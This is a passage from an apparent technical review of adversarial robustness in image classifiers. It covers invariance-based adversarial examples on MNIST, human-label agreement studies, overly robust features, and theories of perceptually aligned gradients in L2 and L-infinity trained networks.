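These rates limit the robust accuracy that a classifier should have. A classifier that agreed with people about every image would change its answer whenever they did, and robust accuracy would count each change as a failure. At a budget of 0.3, such a classifier could score at most 79%, or 86% by the stricter count of 14 images. The L-infinity-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 89.3%, but this is not firm evidence that it was too robust, because with only 100 images the stricter count could easily have been 10 instead of 14. At 0.4, the limit is 63% for the automated images and 12% for the hand-made ones, so a network that scores 80% or 90% must be giving many answers that people would call wrong.

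### Agreement between models and people

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six models on the images that people had given a new label. The table shows how often each model predicted the new label. An asterisk marks results for a norm or budget that the model was not designed to resist, so these results don't count as attacks on the defence.

| Model | L0 (55 images) | L-infinity 0.3 (21 images) | L-infinity 0.4 (37 images) |
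|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| L-infinity-trained, budget 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| L2-trained, budget 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binarised ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse Fourier network, for L0 | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |

The clearest result for adversarial training is at a budget of 0.3, where the L-infinity-trained network missed the new digit on all 21 images (0% agreement with people), even though the changes were within the norm and budget it was trained on. Agreement is higher at 0.4 for most models because a larger change affects the network's answer as well as the person's. Tramèr and colleagues therefore consider a successful image at 0.3 the stronger attack.

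All of the images exceed the L2 limit of 2 used to train the L2 network. Flipping 25 pixels has an L2 norm of 5. Nobody appears to have run a comparable human study with L2-bounded changes to digits. The L2-trained network still has the lowest score on the L0 images, 27%, which is surprising because its gradients contain parts of digits. One possible reason is that the attack is designed to copy only as much of the new digit as people need to recognize it, while L2 training means that a larger change is needed to alter the network's prediction.

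These percentages represent few images. On the L-infinity images at 0.3, 33% is seven images and 5% is one. The choice of ordinary network also matters a lot. Tramèr and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a deeper design than the one Mądry and colleagues trained. In the 2019 paper, the undefended baseline named the new digit on 54% of the L0 images and on none of the L-infinity images, the same score as the L-infinity-trained network. Compared with that baseline, the L-infinity images show that networks miss changes that people see, but they don't show that adversarial training is the cause.

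Agreement with people also doesn't fall steadily as robustness rises. The binarised ABS resists ordinary L0 attacks best, with 63% robust accuracy at 25 pixels against 40% for the L2-trained network, yet it agrees with people more often on the L0 images (47% against 27%). The L-infinity-trained network has no robust accuracy at 25 pixels, yet it still agrees with people much less often than the ResNet-18 does. The models differ in design as well as in robustness, so the table can't separate the effects of the two.

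In a second experiment, Tramèr and colleagues trained the network design of Mądry and colleagues at L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4 and tested each network on the L-infinity images. They also trained networks at L1 budgets up to 15, as a stand-in for L0, and tested those on the L0 images. In both series, agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. The one exception was the network trained at 0.4, which agreed with people slightly more often than other robust networks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

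Agreement fell even for networks trained at L-infinity budgets below 0.1, which are too small to redraw a digit. Training therefore almost never forced a wrong label on these networks, so the argument about $\epsilon^*$ doesn't explain their errors. Keeping the budget small apparently doesn't remove all of the excess invariance. The invariance also extends to larger changes than the training protects against. A network trained at 0.2 was only 6% accurate under PGD at 0.3, and it was still worse than an undefended network at recognising the new digits in images altered by 0.3 or more.

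The same series shows that a network can be trained at a budget of 0.4, where Sharma and Chen's network collapsed to a single answer. Tramèr and colleagues started with a smaller budget, and their network reached 90% accuracy under PGD at 0.4. Adversarial training can thus push a network far above the 63% ceiling.

### A guarantee of the wrong answer

A proof cannot overstate a network's robustness, as PGD might. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity budget of 0.4. They proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change within the budget can alter the network's answer.

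Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 of their automated images at 0.4, including those that had failed to change people's answers, and it gave 96 of them their original label. They report its agreement with people as 63% in their results section and 60% in their introduction. Either could be right, depending on how the network and the people labelled the other four images. But 63% is the better figure to use because it appears where they report the experiment and matches the share of images on which people kept the original label.

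Both percentages overstate how well the network did on the 37 images that people relabelled. It gave a label other than the original on only four images, so it could have identified the new digit in at most four of those 37.

The network agreed with people on six of the 50 hand-made images (12%). People kept the original label on 12% of the images too, so a program that always returned the original label, without processing the altered image, would have done just as well. Tramèr and colleagues describe the network's result as no better than chance.

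The certificate also lets us draw a conclusion about digits that nobody altered. If the hand-made sample is typical, a person can redraw 88% of test digits as another digit within the budget, and the network's answer is guaranteed to stay the same within that budget on 87%. At least 75% of test digits are then in both groups (88 + 87 − 100). For each of these, some image within the budget looks like another digit to people, and the network is guaranteed to get it wrong. With a sample of only 50, the 88% has a margin of error of about nine points, but even at the low end the overlap would be at least about 66%.

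Zhang and colleagues correctly prove that the model's answer stays the same within the perturbation budget, but at a budget of 0.4, keeping the same answer is often a mistake.

### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues ask why training at 0.4 hardly lowers accuracy on ordinary test digits, even if it rewards wrong answers.

Robust networks ignore some changes that people see partly because MNIST doesn't contain the images that the networks get wrong. Its digits are centred, straight and almost purely black and white, so even an unlimited number of them might never include a grey 5 drawn over a fading 3. The L-infinity norm also makes the training data especially easy to fit. Two digits of different classes nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, which puts them a distance of 1 apart. The regions within 0.4 of each image then don't overlap,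 so a network can give each region its own label without contradiction.

That explains robustness on the training set but not on the test set. For robustness at 0.4 to carry over to new digits, the images must contain features that predict the label, survive changes of 0.4, and differ from those people use to recognize digits. Tramèr and colleagues call these overly robust features. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In handwriting generally, this count should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, since anyone can write a 1 with a thick pen. In MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.4 can hardly alter it, because nearly every pixel starts too far from 0.5 to cross it.

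They make the idea precise by extending the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, which had one strong feature and many weak ones. Each example has a true label $z$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The feature $x_1=z/2$ always has the right sign, and it stands for what people look at. A second feature, $x_2$, is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches $z$ with probability

$$\tfrac12\Big(1+\tfrac1k\Big).$$

In the real world, $k$ is large. With $k=100$, the second feature matches the label 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless. A tidy dataset leaves out unusual examples, which the model represents by lowering $k$ to just above 1. At $k=1.02$, the second feature matches the label 99% of the time.

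An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.99 can reverse $x_1$, which takes a change of just over 0.5, but not $x_2$, which takes a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ therefore keeps 99% robust accuracy on the tidy dataset. But its agreement with people falls to zero under attack, because the attacker can reverse the human label on any example by reversing $x_1$.

In this model, if researchers know that $x_2$ shouldn't affect the label, they can randomise it in the training data so that the classifier has to rely on $x_1$. Small rotations and shifts serve a similar purpose for digits. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker first rotated and shifted slightly, then altered within an L-infinity budget. For each training digit, they tried ten random placements and kept the one that did the most damage after forty steps of PGD.

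High robust accuracy at large budgets became harder to reach, as Tramèr and colleagues had predicted. Here a lower score is encouraging, since a high one would require the network to mislabel many images that people can read. But the score still uses the original labels, and the researchers don't report whether networks trained this way named the new digit more often on the images that people had relabelled. The experiment is therefore better evidence that augmentation can warn against excessive budgets than that it fixes the problem. Augmentation also requires someone to know in advance which features should not matter.

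### Training on relabelled digits

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried the more direct remedy of adding human-labelled altered digits to the training data. They made the digits with the L0 and L-infinity attack code from the 2020 study, asked ten people to label 500 of them, and gave each of these images its most common label. They tested each network under PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and on 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had edited by hand.

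| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Agreement with people on edited digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD, then relabelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD and relabelled digits together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

PGD training reduced agreement with people by 22 points. Both networks had the same design, so this supports the view that adversarial training causes much of the loss. The scores for the first two networks are close to the 80% and 56% that Tramèr and colleagues measured on their L0 images. The edits to the digits may therefore be mostly L0 changes, which fall outside the L-infinity budget.

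Adding the relabelled digits after PGD training made the network lose much of its robustness. Training on both kinds of image together recovered over half of the lost agreement, but the network scored ten points lower under PGD. Rauter and colleagues calculate that this combined network does best when between 43% and 90% of the attacks it faces are invariance attacks. The PGD-trained network is better below that range and the ordinary network above it.

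The labels had to come from people, because when Rauter and colleagues used the labels that the attack's program assigned, further training reduced the ordinary network's clean accuracy to 7.9%. They conclude that the program often mislabels its images, which is another reason to distrust any automatic count of invariance errors.

Their results are preliminary. They used 500 altered digits for training and only 100 attacked images for each robustness score, and the scores fluctuated between training rounds. At one point the combined network reached 87% under PGD and 76% agreement, but they noticed this by following the test scores, so it probably overstates what the method would achieve on new images. Still, one network kept most of both kinds of robustness, which shows that the two are not simply opposites.

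### Larger changes to photographs

Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict on photographs once networks can resist large perturbations to them. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, and random noise of the same size was imperceptible. Any L2 budget large enough to include that noise also includes the pineapple. But the photograph experiments described earlier used L2 budgets of about 0.3 to 10, so those networks were not trained to ignore a change as large as the pineapple.

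Networks trained at such modest budgets can even have more sensible invariances than ordinary ones. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search for images that a ResNet50 treats as equivalent to a given photograph. People could recognise significantly more of these images when the network was L2-trained than when it was an ordinary one. In the MNIST experiments, adversarial training made networks agree less with people, but the altered images in those experiments were close to the originals and deliberately showed another class. The search on photographs was much less constrained.

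The L2-trained ResNet50 still had invariances that neither people nor other networks fully shared. L-infinity training gave invariances that were easier to interpret overall than those from L2 training. By contrast, when Gaziv and colleagues changed photographs towards a chosen animal, the changes made with L2-trained networks had more effect on people than those made with L-infinity-trained networks.

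## Why robustness and meaningful perturbations go together, and where they come apart

The input gradients of L2-trained networks contain parts of digits, yet the L2-trained network that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed to recognize most of the new digits that people saw in altered images. Researchers call a gradient perceptually aligned if it looks to people like features of a class. The min-max formula does not require such gradients, so their presence needs an explanation. Existing theories address different parts of the evidence, and most of their tests use photographs.

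### Distance to the boundary

The simplest theory starts with a linear classifier that has no bias and answers according to the sign of $w\cdot x$. The L2 distance from an image to the boundary is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_2}=\|x\|_2\,|\cos\delta|,$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the image and the weight vector. For a given image, the distance is largest when the weights point along the image. The input gradient of this classifier is $w$, so the more robust the classifier is on an image, the more its gradient resembles that image.

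Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, turned this into a measure for networks. They define the alignment of an image and a gradient as

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot g|}{\|g\|_2},$$

where $g$ is now the gradient of the predicted digit's logit. Without a bias, a linear classifier's alignment equals its distance to the boundary. With a bias $b$, the distance can be as large as $\alpha(x)+|b|/\|w\|_2$.

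The bias matters a great deal for digits. Suppose a linear classifier tells 3s from 8s using only the 20 pixels that close the gaps of a 3, with a weight of 1 on each pixel and a bias of −10. A clean 3 then scores −10 and a clean 8 scores +10, so both lie 2.24 from the boundary. The alignment is 4.47 for the 8 but zero for the 3, because the 3 has no ink where the weights are. The smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on the 3 is still a meaningful change, since it draws the missing strokes of an 8 at half brightness. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that black pixels add nothing to $x\cdot g$, even where the gradient is nonzero because the absence of a stroke is evidence.

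To see how far the linear result holds in networks, they trained 16 MNIST models with a penalty on the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient, as Ross and Doshi-Velez did, varying the penalty's strength from 10 to 180,000. For each model, they created 1,000 adversarial examples with each of several gradient-based L2 attacks. The median alignment rose with the median robustness and then levelled off. The two were also closely correlated on individual digits.

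Biases partly explain the levelling-off. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the brightness of an image doubles the logits. This is enough to preserve the linear result, as long as $g$ is the gradient of the difference between the predicted digit's logit and that of the nearest competing digit. In the MNIST models, the product of image and gradient was about as large as that logit difference until the median robustness reached about 2.4. Beyond that point, it quickly fell to less than half of the difference, and the biases supplied the rest. In the example of the 3, the entire score comes from the bias, so a low alignment on MNIST need not mean that the gradient has become less meaningful.

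Etmann and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet with different penalties. Median alignment rose steadily with the models' robustness, but alignment and robustness were uncorrelated on individual photographs. The linear theory therefore describes a trend across models trained on photographs but does not predict which photographs a network will classify robustly.

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) proved a stronger statement for training images. Near an image $x$, a network behaves roughly like a linear classifier with an offset. If the offset can add at most $\lambda$ to the image's distance from the decision boundary, that distance is at most $\|x\|_2+\lambda$, and a network reaches this maximum when its gradient is parallel to the image.

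Following a gradient that copies the image makes a 3 paler or bolder but never turns it into an 8, so such a gradient doesn't capture how digits differ. The maximum is also unattainable for real digits, because a digit with 100 white pixels has an L2 norm of 10, which is more than the median distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with another label. The theorem uses the linear approximation at each image separately, so it doesn't account for other digits nearby. When Walker and colleagues trained a network on a subset of MNIST, stronger data augmentation reduced its alignment, which is consistent with their view that this kind of alignment is characteristic of sparse data.

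### Gradients along the surface of digits

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) compares the gradient with the ways real images vary. A person could write a 3 slightly wider, slant it, thicken its line, or curl its lower end until the gap almost closes. Every version is a plausible digit, and small steps lead from one to the next. Together these images form the low-dimensional surface that Shamir and colleagues describe, usually called the data manifold. Adding speckle or a stray dot in a corner moves an image off this surface.

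At any digit, the gradient of a network's output splits into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ along the surface and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. Let $u$ be random noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of it that leaves the surface. The noise changes the output $f$ by about $g\cdot u$, and the average square of this change is $\sigma^2\|g\|_2^2$. The off-surface part alone gives $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2$. As the noise shrinks,

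$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}\;\to\;\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}.$$

The left side measures how strongly the network reacts to off-surface noise, and the right side measures how much of its gradient points off the surface. So a network that hardly reacts to off-surface noise must have a gradient that runs along the surface. This is nearly a restatement, and it doesn't explain why robust training should make a network insensitive to off-surface changes in particular.

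For that step, Srinivas and colleagues have an argument rather than a proof. A penalty on the squared gradient is the sum of two penalties:

$$\lambda\|g\|_2^2=\lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2.$$

All training images lie on the surface, so the network needs some gradient along it to tell them apart. Shrinking this part of the gradient eventually lowers accuracy, but shrinking the part that points off the surface does not. In a linear classifier with weight decay, the off-surface part shrinks to exactly zero. For example, a corner pixel that is black in every training image gets a weight of zero, because any other value would add to the penalty without helping to classify a digit.

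Splitting the size of the gradient into an on-surface and an off-surface part relies on Pythagoras' theorem, so it suits L2 training. L-infinity training penalises the L1 norm of the gradient, which does not split this way.

Srinivas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 networks, using a gradient penalty, training with random noise, and L2 adversarial training, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. For each photograph, they used an autoencoder to estimate 128 on-surface directions out of 3,072. They then perturbed the photographs by a fixed distance along the surface or away from it. Ordinary networks were more sensitive to the off-surface changes. As robust training became stronger, sensitivity to off-surface changes fell steadily, while sensitivity to on-surface changes stayed about the same. With very strong training, on-surface sensitivity fell too, and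 accuracy dropped with it.

A network can react more to on-surface changes than to off-surface ones and still have a mostly off-surface gradient, because only 128 of the 3,072 directions lie along the surface. If it reacted equally to both, about 4% of its squared gradient would lie along the surface. For that share to reach half, small on-surface changes would have to move the output about 4.8 times as much as off-surface changes of the same length.

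The researchers also compared each network's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, would change the photograph to make it more probable. As robustness increased, the similarity rose and then fell. The researchers measured similarity with a program that compares the responses of another network, AlexNet, so this experiment does not show directly what people would see.

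Srinivas and colleagues call the declining stage excessive robustness, and on CIFAR-10 a sharp fall in accuracy reveals it. Accuracy doesn't reveal it on MNIST, where even training at an L-infinity budget of 0.4 hardly lowers accuracy on ordinary digits.

### The ideal classifier's gradient

A gradient along the surface of digits could still show features that have nothing to do with the label, such as the slant of the handwriting. Srinivas and colleagues therefore consider an ideal classifier, which knows exactly how probable every image is for each digit. If only 3 and 8 are plausible and both are equally common, its gradient is

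$$\nabla\log p(3\mid x)=p(8\mid x)\,\big(\nabla\log p(x\mid 3)-\nabla\log p(x\mid 8)\big).$$

Changes that would make the image more plausible as a 3 and as an 8 by the same amount cancel out. The remaining changes make it a better 3 and a worse 8, or the reverse if an attacker follows the gradient downhill. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect strokes in the perturbation, and it resembles the geometry behind ABS. The argument applies to a trained network only to the extent that the network approximates the ideal classifier.

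Srinivas and colleagues propose that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they highlight the parts of the image that carry information about the label. They call these parts the signal and the rest the distractor. They point out that ordinary MNIST has no distractor, because the whole digit matters and the background is black, so they added one by placing the letter A above or below each digit. They trained an ordinary ResNet18 and one that resisted L2 attacks with budgets of 1, 4 or 8.

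Both networks tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network. So on these images, robust training helped the network ignore the irrelevant letter. But the letter was the same in every image and never overlapped the digit, so ignoring it is far easier than finding which strokes separate a 3 from an 8, which the experiment does not test.

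### Why L-infinity training gives sparse gradients

L-infinity training produces clean-looking gradients for a different reason. An L-infinity attack raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, so training against it penalises the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This penalty tends to set small entries to zero, as it does with the weights of the linear classifiers.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the amount of data and the width of the network grow while the budget and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. In that limit, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimises the average L1 norm of its gradient plus a measure of its complexity. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial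 training that matches the usual form only for certain losses. It also assumes that the data fill a region of input space, whereas Srinivas and colleagues assume a thin surface, which describes MNIST better.

In experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, gradients became sparser as the L-infinity budget grew. Neither L2 training nor weight decay had this effect on CIFAR-10. Sparsity probably explains some of the praise for L-infinity gradient maps, since a mostly blank map is easier to read than a noisy one. But a blank area may hide something important, such as the gaps of a 3 on MNIST, which pixel thresholds can blank out.

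### Which one causes the other

If robustness itself produces aligned gradients, they should also appear in networks that became robust without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and combines the network's answers. When they changed an image's pixels to raise the score of a chosen class, an ordinary network generally gave a grainy version of the original. Smoothed networks gave images resembling the chosen class, as earlier work had found for adversarially trained networks. Gradient penalties and noise training gave similar results in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so aligned gradients do not depend on PGD.

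*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives a theoretical reason. It calculates how the training loss changes as the noise grows and finds that the change contains an objective for aligning gradients.

Smoothing has a simpler effect too, which makes it a less independent test than it seems. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[f(x+u)\big]=\mathbb{E}_u\big[\nabla_x f(x+u)\big].$$

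Averaging the gradient over 100 noisy copies of an image makes its speckle ten times fainter if the speckle varies independently between copies, while any stroke that appears in every copy keeps its full strength. A visualisation technique called SmoothGrad does this with ordinary networks, and its maps tend to look sharper than a single gradient. Part of a smoothed classifier's alignment may therefore come from the averaging rather than from what the network learned.

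A network can also be robust without having an informative gradient. A network that rounds each pixel to black or white has an input gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded image. Yet the binarised network that Schott and colleagues tested kept 64% accuracy under L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. So the link between robustness and meaningful perturbations depends on how a network becomes robust, and on MNIST it is unusually easy to make a network robust without aligned gradients.

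Ganz, Kawar and Elad examined the converse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022). According to Srinivas and colleagues, they found that training a network to have approximately aligned gradients can make it more robust, which would mean that alignment is more than a by-product of robustness.

It is hard to isolate the effect of alignment, however, because training that changes a gradient's direction may also change its length. Etmann and colleagues illustrate this with a penalty they propose for future work:

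$$\lambda\big(\|x\|_2^2\,\|g\|_2^2-(x\cdot g)^2\big).$$

The penalty is zero when the gradient is parallel to the image. But halving the gradient's length without changing its direction also cuts the penalty to a quarter, and shortening gradients is a known way to make a model more robust. Etmann and colleagues warn that the effects of length and direction may therefore be confused. A cleaner experiment would change the direction of the gradients while keeping the ratio of the logit differences to the gradient lengths fixed.

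Walker and colleagues tested a kernel method on many tabular datasets rather than images. They initialized its feature matrix from the covariance of the data, which encourages alignment. Average alignment rose from 0.31 to 0.38, and the share of correctly classified examples that PGD could fool fell from 71.6% to 68.3%. Accuracy on clean examples also fell, from 84.9% to 83.2%. The gain in robustness is small, and the new initialization may have changed more than the alignment.

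Researchers already use robust networks to produce meaningful image changes, even though it is unsettled why these networks produce them. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) create images that show how a photograph would have to change for an ordinary classifier to give a different answer. They cite the work on aligned gradients as motivation and measure the size of each change by its effect on a robust network's internal features.

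### L2 against L-infinity on photographs

Comparing the two norms fairly requires matching their budgets. In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023) paired ImageNet networks that had about the same clean accuracy, then tested them on altered images, including some that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shown an elephant with a lion's texture, most people answer "elephant", while ordinary networks tend to answer "lion". These are the results for ResNet50.

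| Measure | Ordinary | L2, budget 3 | L-infinity, budget 4/255 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.8% | 62.8% | 63.9% | – |
| Correct shape despite conflicting texture | 17.4% | 44.0% | 43.1% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy on blurred images (low-pass) | 39.0% | 40.3% | 38.5% | 56.1% |
| Accuracy on images with only fine detail (high-pass) | 33.7% | 26.2% | 30.7% | 46.4% |
| Average accuracy on all altered images | 54.5% | 53.0% | 53.1% | – |
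| Consistency with people's errors | 17.9% | 23.9% | 24.7% | – |

Adversarial training under either norm more than doubled the share of answers based on shape, but the share remained far from the human level. By this measure, neither norm gave more human-like answers overall, since the difference between them was small and the better norm depended on the network. On the conflicting images, L2 training led by two points for the smaller ResNet18, and L-infinity training led by 1.6 points for a wider ResNet50.

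Two networks can answer equally well and still have gradients that lead to very different images. The tie in the table is therefore consistent with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that L2-trained networks are better for generating perturbations that change what people see.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* seems to favour the invariances that come from L-infinity training, but that comparison used other L-infinity-trained networks to evaluate them. Its human experiment, in which 25 people chose among 12 classes for each image, covered only ordinary and L2-trained networks.

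For that experiment, the researchers searched for images that a ResNet50 represented as differently as possible at a chosen depth while its response for the class stayed nearly the same. People recognised more images from the L2-trained network than from the ordinary one at every depth, but the difference was smaller in the deeper layers. The L2-trained network's images were easiest to recognise when the search changed the pixels directly and hardest when it changed the representation in a deep layer, while the ordinary network showed the reverse order. L2 training therefore seems to make a network's tolerance for pixel changes more human-like than its tolerance for more abstract changes. The search produced all its images with a generator trained on natural pictures, which may have made both networks' images easier to recognise.

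On photographs, the human evidence favours L2 training for producing meaningful changes, and the two norms are about equal for classifying altered images. On MNIST, the ratings that Golan and colleagues collected also favour L2, but they tested only one network for each kind of training.

### Robust networks that accept meaningless images

An aligned gradient at a real image does not guarantee that everything the network assigns to a class looks like that class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how varied the accepted images are. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. After collecting many such images, they computed the variances $\lambda_j$ along the principal directions in which the images differed, and from these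 an effective number of dimensions:

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If the images vary equally in every direction, $d$ equals the number of pixel values, here 3,072. If they all lie along one line, $d$ equals 1.

Real photographs of one class had about 10 effective dimensions, while the images an ordinary network accepted as that class had about 3,060. Across 18 networks, the dimension of the accepted images fell as robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks. A second method of estimating dimensions gave the same ordering.

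Robust accuracy can also rise a long way before the images a network accepts for a class become recognisable to people. A network with 43.2% robust accuracy still accepted images that looked like noise for all ten classes. One with 71.1% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, which were among its classes with the fewest dimensions (140, 133 and 80).

Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because the region a network accepts has high dimension, and a region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. To support this, they model the accepted region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in $D$-dimensional space. If the ellipsoid is wide enough, its average squared distance from a random image is about $(D-d)/6$. For $D=3{,}072$, the distance is about 21.7 when $d=250$ and 22.6 when $d=10$, so reducing the dimension from 250 to the level of real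 photographs would add only 4%. The model helps to explain why ordinary networks are so fragile, but it gives little reason to blame the remaining errors of the best networks on dimension.

The measurement method itself also links dimension to distance. Noise needs only a tiny change to reach the 90% threshold on an ordinary network, so the collected images remain almost as varied as the noise they started from. On a robust network, the search must change the noise much more, which can remove that variety. The correlation across the 18 networks is informative, but it does not show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. The threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically assign correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%.

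The argument about surfaces suggests why a robust network can still accept so many meaningless images. A robust linear classifier ignores every change at right angles to the training data, so it stays confident that an image is a 3 however much of such a change is added, even when the added pattern hides the digit. Its gradient lies entirely along the data, but it accepts images far from the data in any direction it ignores. Ignoring these changes protects a digit from speckle, but it also means that speckle never counts as evidence against the digit. ABS does count speckle as evidence against the digit, which helps to explain why noise did not fool ABS as it fooled the L-infinity-trained MNIST network.
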